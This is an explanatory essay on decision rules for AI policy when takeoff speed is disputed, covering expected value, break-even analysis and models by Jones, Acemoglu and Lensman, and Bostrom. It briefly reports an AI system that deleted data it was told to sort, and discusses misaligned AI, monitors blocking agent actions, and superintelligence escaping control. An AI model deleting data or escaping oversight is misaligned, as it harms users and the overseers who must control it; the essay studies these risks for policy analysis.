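# Decision rules for AI policy under deep uncertainty about takeoff

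## The choice facing policymakers and why its probabilities are disputed

A decision rule is a procedure for choosing among options when their results depend on something the chooser does not know. Governments making AI policy need one because their expert advisers disagree about how quickly AI will surpass human abilities and how dangerous that would be. Economists, philosophers and policy analysts have proposed several rules, only some of which require probabilities. Different rules can recommend opposite policies on the same facts.

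Much of the disagreement concerns takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI. A fast takeoff takes months or a few years. The usual explanation for such speed is recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the work of AI research, and the better systems that result do more of it. A slow takeoff takes much longer, so institutions have time to adjust as it happens.

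The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are near one end of this debate. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect its economic and social effects to take decades, and reject fast-takeoff scenarios. Their main argument is that even if laboratories invented new methods much faster, companies would still need time to build products from them, and people would still need time to reorganise their work around those products. Electric power did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because the large gains came only when factory owners redesigned their factories around production lines.

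*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, argues that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce systems that make most claims about AI's limits irrelevant. The paper finds little reassurance in slow adoption by hospitals and courts, because the adopters who matter most in its scenario are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military, and an AI company faces no particular obstacle to using its own latest model. It accepts that progress will be continuous but disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how fast it will be.

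### A dilemma over defences

The forecasters' dispute matters to governments because the two futures call for different precautions. In Part IV of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that defending against uncontrollable superintelligence may worsen the risks of ordinary AI, and that guarding against the latter may make a superintelligence harder to contain.

The first option, restriction, limits who may build, release or obtain powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call it nonproliferation, and their examples include export controls on hardware, licences for building powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. If superintelligence is coming, restriction is appealing because a government can watch a handful of developers far more easily than thousands. If AI is a normal technology, the same limits concentrate the market in a few firms.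 Many applications then depend on one model, and a flaw in that model exposes all of them, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Only researchers inside those few firms have the deep access that safety research needs. A defence that relies on keeping models scarce also fails all at once if someone leaks the parameters.

Resilience has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It strengthens society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and it keeps AI widely available, partly so that defenders have it too. Narayanan and Kapoor think it protects better against terrorism, cyberattacks and the abuse of concentrated power. They concede that some resilience measures, such as open model releases, could unleash a superintelligence that nobody could then control. They do not expect much from a compromise between the two approaches, but they list measures, such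 as transparency requirements, that would help in either future.

They favor one side of the dilemma they describe, recommending resilience for now and more readiness to change course if the trajectory of AI changes. They also argue that nonproliferation could not be enforced without unprecedented international coordination and might make catastrophic risks worse. This last claim is hard to reconcile with the dilemma, because if restriction fails against superintelligence and also does harm in the ordinary case, policymakers have no reason to choose it. How much restriction would achieve in a fast takeoff therefore matters as much as how likely a fast takeoff is.

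### Kinds of uncertainty

People mean different things when they call the future of AI "uncertain", and the differences affect which decision rules a government can use.

The mildest case is risk, where the chooser can list the possible outcomes and attach a well-founded probability to each. Parts of AI safety already fit this description. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August 2026. A live monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. With a record that large, the company can forecast how many actions will be blocked next month, much as an insurer forecasts car accidents, provided its agents and their tasks stay roughly the same.

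Under bounded uncertainty, the decision-maker knows only that a probability lies within some range. A security team might agree that the chance of someone stealing a model's parameters this year is between 1% and 10%, but have no reason to prefer any figure in that range. A narrow range is almost as useful as a single number, but usefulness falls as the range widens, until a range of 1% to 99% is almost useless.

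Under pure Knightian uncertainty, the chooser can describe the outcomes but cannot assign any probabilities to them. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated measurable risk from uncertainty that nobody can measure. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, catastrophe from superintelligence fits this description because there is no class of similar past events to count and no precise model from which to calculate. Forecasters who publish probabilities for such events clearly disagree with them.

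Under ignorance, the decision-maker cannot even list the possible outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what might follow the world of advanced AI they describe. They point out that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial society but could not have predicted computers.

Policy analysts use a broader term, deep uncertainty, for situations in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model or the value of the outcomes. In AI policy, people disagree about all three. The two camps dispute the probabilities and hold different models of how AI affects society, and people with different moral views disagree about how much worse extinction would be than a disaster that leaves survivors.

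### Evidence on takeoff speed in late 2026

There is far more evidence about takeoff than there was in 2025, and much of it shows acceleration, but its meaning is disputed.

Language models learn to predict text in a stage called pretraining, and loss measures how poorly they predict it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same withheld sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the record for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

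Several things weaken the inference from this to a takeoff. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the data but notes that the test sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. He adds that loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's progress came mostly from later stages of training. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this is because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Two broader capability indexes, ECI and MCI, show no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR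 tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work.

The drop may also have a mundane explanation. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the gains from two years of ordinary human research then arrived at once, helped by computing power the company had not yet exploited. A graph that covers less than a year of fast progress would look much the same whether it showed these delayed gains or the start of a feedback loop.

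Evidence from inside Anthropic bears more directly on feedback. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had unusual access to the company. They estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

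Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply for research labour. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress must more than double. It must run 2.5 times as fast if computing power had been contributing half as much as algorithms, and 3 times as fast if the two had been contributing equally. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of each, labour alone must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra settles on about 10 because easy discoveries run out faster at the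 higher pace. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12. If the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

That forecast depends on whether the acceleration compounds. In a late-2026 comment on METR's assessment, posted in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) gives a reason to doubt that it does. OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same one-time gain a year later. A one-time gain would leave progress faster but steady, whereas a feedback loop would keep speeding it up, and a year of noisy data is not enough to tell which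 is happening.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI performs. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February. To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories (IT之家). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models graded the degree of automation. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. The rise is steep even allowing for possible bias in having Anthropic's own models do the grading. But the index doesn't measure how fast research proceeds, and the slowest remaining steps could still limit the pace even if AI led a quarter of the tasks.

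Google DeepMind's experience fits that possibility. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI was writing over 75% of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). In late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, though *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the loop runs on its own. The two statements are compatible if AI now contributes heavily to progress that would otherwise have slowed, but Kavukcuoglu's was an interview remark, which is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

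METR's November tests of judgement are another reason for caution. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. A computer can't readily check the choice of a research direction, and if humans still have to make such choices, this could slow the whole loop of AI improving AI.

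A policymaker who reads these arguments will find respectable grounds for quite different expectations. The AI Futures Project treats a fast takeoff as the likely course of events, and Mowshowitz thinks that full recursive self-improvement could arrive in 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor think that both the benefits and the risks of AI lie mainly in its deployment, so further evidence of rapid progress inside the laboratories would not necessarily change their minds.

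### States, policies and payoffs

Decision theory offers a way to formalize this disagreement. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) lays out the standard ingredients. A decision-maker chooses from a set of policies without knowing which state of the world is the true one. The states are the ways the world might turn out that the decision-maker does not control. Each combination of a policy *c* and a state *s* has a payoff *w*(*c*, *s*), a number for how good the result is. The decision-maker must list the states in advance, so the method handles uncertainty about which listed state is true but does not help with possibilities missing from the list.

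Suppose a government recognises two states. In "slow", AI develops gradually. In "fast", takeoff is fast and goes badly. (A fast takeoff that goes well would need its own column.) The government can choose Resilience or Restriction, as described above, or a third policy, Hedge, which adds moderate safeguards and a readiness to act, with a small loss if takeoff is slow. The payoffs are invented and in arbitrary units.

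| Policy | Slow | Fast |
|---|---:|---:|
| Resilience | 100 | −1,000 |
| Hedge | 92 | −960 |
| Restriction | 40 | −950 |

In the slow state Resilience does best, because AI remains widely available and its benefits spread. Hedge does 8 points worse and Restriction 60 points worse. In the fast state every policy ends in disaster, and the best does only 50 points out of 1,000 better than the worst. These fast-state values are a substantive assumption, and someone who believes that early restrictions could prevent the disaster would put very different numbers in the right-hand column.

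A decision-maker should discard dominated policies before applying any controversial rule. Policy *d* weakly dominates policy *c* if *w*(*d*, *s*) ≥ *w*(*c*, *s*) in every state and *w*(*d*, *s*) > *w*(*c*, *s*) in at least one. Choosing *c* would then mean accepting a worse result in some state without getting a better one in any other. Discarding dominated policies requires no probabilities, and Dominitz and Manski report that researchers agree on this step almost unanimously.

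Dominance eliminates none of these policies, because in every pair each policy is better in one state and worse in the other. Moving from Resilience to Hedge loses 8 points if takeoff is slow and gains 40 if it is fast. Moving from Hedge to Restriction loses 52 points if takeoff is slow and gains 10 if it is fast. Moving from Resilience to Restriction therefore loses 60 points if takeoff is slow and gains 50 if it is fast.

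That would change if Restriction's payoff in the fast state were slightly lower. At −960 or lower, Hedge would dominate it, and at −1,000 or lower, Resilience would too. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nonproliferation worsens catastrophic risks, Restriction drops out whatever the chance of a fast takeoff. With the payoffs unchanged, a government sure of a slow takeoff could choose Resilience, and one sure of a disastrous fast takeoff could choose Restriction.

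A government that is sure of neither, and accepts the payoffs as they stand, still needs a rule for choosing among the three policies. Dominitz and Manski say there are at most "reasonable" ways to do this, and no single optimal one.

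## Expected value: weighing each outcome by its probability

The most familiar rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected value, the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its state. If *P*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, the expected value of policy *c* is

EV(*c*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *w*(*c*, *s*), summed over every state *s*.

Unlike dominance, the expected-value rule needs a probability for every state. The worked table of invented payoffs above has only two states, so one probability is enough. If *p* is the probability of "fast", the probability of "slow" is 1 − *p*. The expected value of Resilience is then 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. We can calculate the expected values of the other two policies in the same way.

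| Policy | Expected value | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% | *p* = 90% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Resilience | 100 − 1,100*p* | −10 | −450 | −890 |
| Hedge | 92 − 1,052*p* | −13.2 | −434 | −854.8 |
| Restriction | 40 − 990*p* | −59 | −455 | −851 |

Resilience has the highest expected value at *p* = 0 but falls fastest as *p* rises. It ties with Hedge where 100 − 1,100*p* = 92 − 1,052*p*, which gives *p* = 8/48, or about 16.7%. Hedge ties with Restriction at *p* = 52/62, or about 83.9%. A government following this rule would choose Resilience if it put the probability of a disastrous fast takeoff below 16.7%, Hedge if between 16.7% and 83.9%, and Restriction if above 83.9%.

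Both switch points follow the same formula. If moving to a more cautious policy loses *L* points when takeoff is slow and gains *G* points when it is fast, the move raises expected value once *p* exceeds *L*/(*L* + *G*). The size of the disaster does not appear in this formula. Subtracting a million points from every payoff in the fast column would not change the switch points, because no policy would avoid any of the extra loss.

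Suppose that policy makes a large difference in a fast takeoff. In the strong-effect version of the table, the slow payoffs stay the same, and so does the fast payoff of −1,000 for Resilience, but the fast payoffs become −500 for Hedge and −200 for Restriction. Hedge overtakes Resilience when the probability of a fast takeoff passes 8/508, or about 1.6%, and Restriction overtakes Hedge at 52/352, or about 14.8%. A government that puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 10% should now choose Hedge, and one that puts it at 20% should choose Restriction.

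A worse outcome strengthens the case for a policy only if the policy has some chance of averting it, because the expected benefit is the severity of the outcome multiplied by that chance. Hedge's payoff of −960 in the worked table could represent a 4% chance of turning a loss of 1,000 into no loss. If the disaster were ten times as bad and the chance stayed at 4%, Hedge's advantage over Resilience would rise from 40 points to 400, and the first switch point would fall to about 2%.

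The two camps therefore need to argue about the payoffs as well as the probability of a fast takeoff. Under the strong-effect payoffs, a sceptic who puts that probability at 3% and a worried forecaster who puts it at 14% should both choose Hedge. Two officials who agree on 10% should choose differently if one accepts the worked table and the other accepts the strong-effect payoffs.

### Break-even analysis

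A switch point is also a break-even probability: how likely a fast takeoff would have to be for a given policy to be worth adopting. Officials who use break-even analysis have to judge only whether the true probability is above or below that figure, which is often easier than agreeing on the probability itself.

Suppose a government's advisers agree only that the chance of a fast takeoff is between 1% and 10%. In the worked table, that is enough to choose Resilience, which has the highest expected value at any probability below 16.7%. In the strong-effect version, the range rules out Restriction, which beats Hedge only above 14.8%, but it doesn't settle the choice between Hedge and Resilience, because their break-even point of 1.6% falls within the range.

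Real disagreements about AI are wider than that. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) notes that the 25th and 75th percentiles of expert and forecaster estimates of AI's extreme risks differ by a factor of about 100. A range that wide will contain most of the break-even points people are likely to argue over, even if the estimates are reliable.

The method also takes the payoffs as given. Hedge's break-even point fell from 16.7% to 1.6% solely because the fast payoffs changed, so officials who disagree about what safeguards would achieve in a fast takeoff will also disagree about the threshold. Break-even analysis works best for policies that lose little if takeoff is slow, because when *L* is close to zero, the threshold is low for almost any estimate of *G*, as long as the policy does some good.

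### Catastrophic risk in US regulation

Expected value already has an official role in American government. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) explains that, at the time, an executive order and a guidance document called Circular A-4 required federal agencies to evaluate proposed regulations by one of two methods. Cost-effectiveness analysis identifies the cheapest way to reach a fixed target. Benefit-cost analysis estimates a regulation's effects in money, weighting uncertain ones by their probabilities, and the regulation passes only if its benefits exceed its costs.

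In practice, agencies mostly left catastrophes out of their assessments. Phillips-Robins found no public regulatory assessment that tried to value preventing bioterrorism or controlling misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Some of the climate models behind the government's estimate of the cost of carbon emissions omitted extreme warming. The Supreme Court had allowed agencies, in some circumstances, to round small and uncertain risks of disaster to zero. Rounding alone can change which policy is favoured. Under the strong-effect payoffs, a 2% chance of a fast takeoff favours Hedge, but treating that chance as zero favours Resilience.

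Phillips-Robins wants agencies to do the calculation for catastrophic risks too, but not to rely on it alone. One reason is fat tails, which are probability distributions in which extreme events are much more common than in a bell curve. Pandemics, wars and stock-market crashes follow such distributions. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the tail is fat enough, and people are averse to risk in the way economists usually assume, the expected cost of a catastrophe can be infinite, which would justify spending almost all of national income to prevent it. An analyst can avoid this by putting a finite cost on human extinction, but the answer then depends heavily on the cost chosen. A later section covers a related problem, caused by tiny probabilities of enormous losses. Phillips-Robins therefore proposes that agencies support the numbers with a written argument that would be persuasive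 without them.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) writes that policy analysts routinely publish exact predictions based on limited data and assumptions they cannot support, which he calls "incredible certitude". Readers can't tell from a single figure for net benefit how much it would change if one disputed input were different. The best quantitative work on AI openly varies its inputs, and some of these changes reverse its policy advice.

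### How much to spend on safety

The Stanford economist Charles Jones treats extinction from AI as a risk of death for people alive today. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the value that US agencies place on an average American life when they set safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, the United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP during Covid-19, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

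In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. At the end of a period, ten years in the baseline case, extinction either happens or does not. Safety spending should rise until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, that condition is

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *δ* is the probability of extinction and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of annual consumption. *η* is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones tries deliberately low values of 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *v* ($10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000). The product is 1.8%, so even these values justify spending nearly 2% of GDP.

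The full model lets effectiveness vary with the amount spent. Its baseline assumes that the risk is 1%, that unlimited spending could remove half of it, and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Changing one input at a time gives these results.

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, % of GDP |
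|---|---:|
| None | 15.8 |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable at all | 5.9 |
| Extinction risk of 0.1% | 0 |

Halving the value of life roughly halves the best budget but leaves it large, and the value would have to fall by more than two-thirds before it reached zero. The effectiveness of safety spending matters more because it is much less certain. Jones considers values from 0 to 99%, which suggests that nobody knows how much risk the spending would remove. If spending a year's GDP removed 10% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best budget would be zero.

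To allow for uncertainty about all the inputs together, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third. Each simulation finds the best budget for someone who knows the values drawn, but a real government has to set one budget without knowing them. If it averaged the benefits over the same draws before choosing, it would spend something, because the cases in which spending works well would outweigh those in which the first dollars are wasted.

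Jones also assumes that companies will develop AI and that safety costs only money. The result therefore supports an expensive form of Hedge, but it does not show that Restriction is worthwhile, because Restriction also gives up some of the benefits of AI.

### How fast to adopt a risky technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) includes the benefits of AI in the calculation. In its model, the economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, an event the paper calls a disaster, and some sectors that have switched by then will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster.

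The expected loss shrinks as time passes without a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and assume that if one is, it will arrive after 20 years on average. After 20 quiet years, the probability that it is still coming falls to about 8%. They also assume that damage in each sector would be one to five times the sector's output, that half of the sectors using the technology could not stop using it, and that society discounts the future at 4% a year.

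With the old technology growing at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower for the better technology because its potential for damage grows along with its abilities, and because a short delay sacrifices little when the benefits will keep growing for a very long time. The planner in this model maximises expected value and has no special aversion to risk. It is cautious because the harm is irreversible and waiting gives it a chance to learn. The worked table doesn't capture this effect because the government there chooses once and never learns anything.

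The result about faster growth holds only if the damages are large. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although adoption should still be gradual. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

The assumption about learning is more doubtful. In the model, society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo point to later work by the economist Joshua Gans in which society learns only if people adopt the technology. If so, society learns nothing by keeping it out of every sector, and a trial in a few sectors looks better than a general delay. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar reason for wanting AI widely available to researchers and defenders.

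The model is also of little use for a fast takeoff. It requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate of 4% a year, and it allows decades for reassuring evidence to accumulate. A takeoff lasting months would break both conditions. The advice to adopt gradually over forty years therefore applies to the slow-takeoff state, where firms would otherwise move too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

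### When to launch superintelligence

Acemoglu and Lensman do not count the people who die during a delay. These deaths are central to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch cures ageing and cuts everyone's annual risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If *x* is the probability of failure, launching now increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This threshold is so high mainly because success adds so many years to people's lives. If it added only 20, the highest acceptable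 risk would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. A typical person has about a one-in-forty chance of dying during each year of waiting, so another year is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than about 2.5%. In his model, it is best to launch immediately if the risk starts at 5% and falls by a tenth each year, and to wait eight months if it starts at 20%.

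*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times under many combinations of assumptions. These are the ones for an initial risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, life after launch twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
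| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

In the top row, discounting at 3% a year reverses the advice, and assuming that life after the launch is twice as good reverses it back. Discounting at this rate means treating a year of life as worth about 3% less for each year one has to wait for it. This shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, but the 40 years people already expect only to about 18. The highest risk worth taking, compared with never launching, therefore drops from 97% to about 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it rises to about 72%. When safety research is rapid, these changes make little difference, because a few years of work remove most of the danger either way.

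Another version of the model assumes that researchers will make safety progress fastest once they have the finished system to study. Bostrom then advises developing the system quickly and pausing before deploying it, usually for a few months to a few years. The pause should be longer if tests go badly or if medicine improves without superintelligence. In one scenario with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if death rates before the launch fall to the level that a successful launch would bring.

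The case for accepting risk also depends on the available alternatives. In an earlier model, Jones found that a large extinction risk could be worth accepting for much faster economic growth if AI also reduced mortality. Houlden (2024), in a summary and extension of *The AI Dilemma*, adds the option of pausing for safety work and allows for some economic growth without AI. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

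In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom does list many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving research into military programmes or becoming a permanent ban, but he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Whose lives count

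Jones's baseline and Bostrom's models give no weight to people not yet born. Counting just one future generation, equal in size to the present population, strengthens Jones's conclusion by raising the best safety budget from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

Counting all future people can reverse Bostrom's advice. Extinction would destroy a future containing vastly more lives than exist today, whereas a delay would only postpone that future, although many people now alive would die in the meantime. Bostrom acknowledges that even very long delays can be best on this view if they reduce the risk of extinction, and he leaves the full analysis to other work. The 97% figure is therefore a poor guide to acceptable risk for readers who care about future generations.

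People alive today also have conflicting interests. Someone who is old or seriously ill has little to lose from an early launch and may not survive a long wait, while a healthy young person can wait for the risk to fall. Bostrom argues that a government that gives priority to the worst off should therefore prefer a somewhat earlier launch.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on the argument from future generations, because it would require extreme sacrifices from the present one. In their view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people now living, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's baseline supports this. But the same restriction allows Bostrom to recommend launching superintelligence at risks that most people would find appalling. A government that counts only living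 people to justify a safety budget would need some other reason to refuse an early launch, such as discounting, doubt about the 1,400 years, or confidence that a delay would make the launch much safer.

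## Whether probabilities of AI catastrophe are good enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can provide a usable probability of AI catastrophe for the expected-value rule. Their article, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in July 2024. They don't object to forecasting as research or to companies using forecasts privately. But they argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and officials who rely on a forecast can explain that forecast only if the forecaster can. The explanation matters most when a policy is costly and its burden falls unevenly, as with limits on open models.

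A forecaster might persuade a doubter by counting similar past events, calculating from a reliable model, or asking the doubter to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these methods works for extinction caused by AI.

### Past events and models

A car insurer estimates risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, a group called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction from AI, analysts have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether its makers would lose control of it.

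Forecasts of nuclear war have a similar weakness, yet people take them seriously. The AI Futures Project points out that on Metaculus, a forecasting website, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. There has been only one nuclear conflict in 80 years, and no reasonable forecaster would rely on that record alone.

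The comparison shows that a thin record and some disagreement do not make a probability useless. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this by calling the lack of a reference class a matter of degree. But the degree matters. The Metaculus range spans a factor of 2.5. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best exercise of its kind, and there the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48.

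Researchers can use a model to calculate the probability of at least one existential risk, the impact of a large asteroid. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI has no equivalent physics. Some researchers have compared AI with the human brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need, but the comparison rests on much shakier assumptions and leaves out loss of control.

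The law professor Tokson (2024) suggests in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that a forecaster without a model of the whole process can still estimate the probability of each step. He uses three steps: someone builds AI more capable than humans, the AI is misaligned, and humanity then dies out. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the probability of extinction. Each step has precedents. Machines already beat people at chess and Go, one AI system told to sort data quickly deleted the data instead, and humans and invasive species have wiped out many less capable animals.

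This makes an estimate easier to explain, which is much of what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, but does little to narrow its range. If each of the three steps, given the ones before it, could have a probability anywhere from 10% to 50%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 12.5%. The precedents show that each step is possible but give little evidence of how likely it is.

### Personal judgement and track records

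The tournament's participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. They had months to persuade one another and a financial incentive to do so. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster.

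Narayanan and Kapoor devised a thought experiment to show that a good record on other questions would not show whom to trust. One forecaster reports the true probability of every event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster is wrong about only a fraction *ε* of events, where *ε* is the 1% floor. Under the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, the error worsens the score by an average of about *ε* on those events, and so by about *ε*² overall. Random variation in the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so telling the two forecasters apart takes about 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, another standard measure, it takes about a trillion.

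These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all of them about events that are not rare. A tester could ask the second forecaster 1,000 questions about rare events. If the true probabilities averaged 0.5%, about five of the events would happen but the forecaster would have predicted ten, a fairly strong hint that the forecaster's probabilities for rare events are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is harder to answer. They argue that someone who judges rare events well in general may still judge AI badly, because it resembles nothing they have practised on.

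By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three benchmarks, while superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to prefer the superforecasters if one must listen to somebody, although predicting test scores is a different task from predicting extinction. Knowing how soon forecasters expect powerful AI does not help identify the more accurate ones either, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters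 predict 2025 AI progress?* found similar accuracy among people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later.

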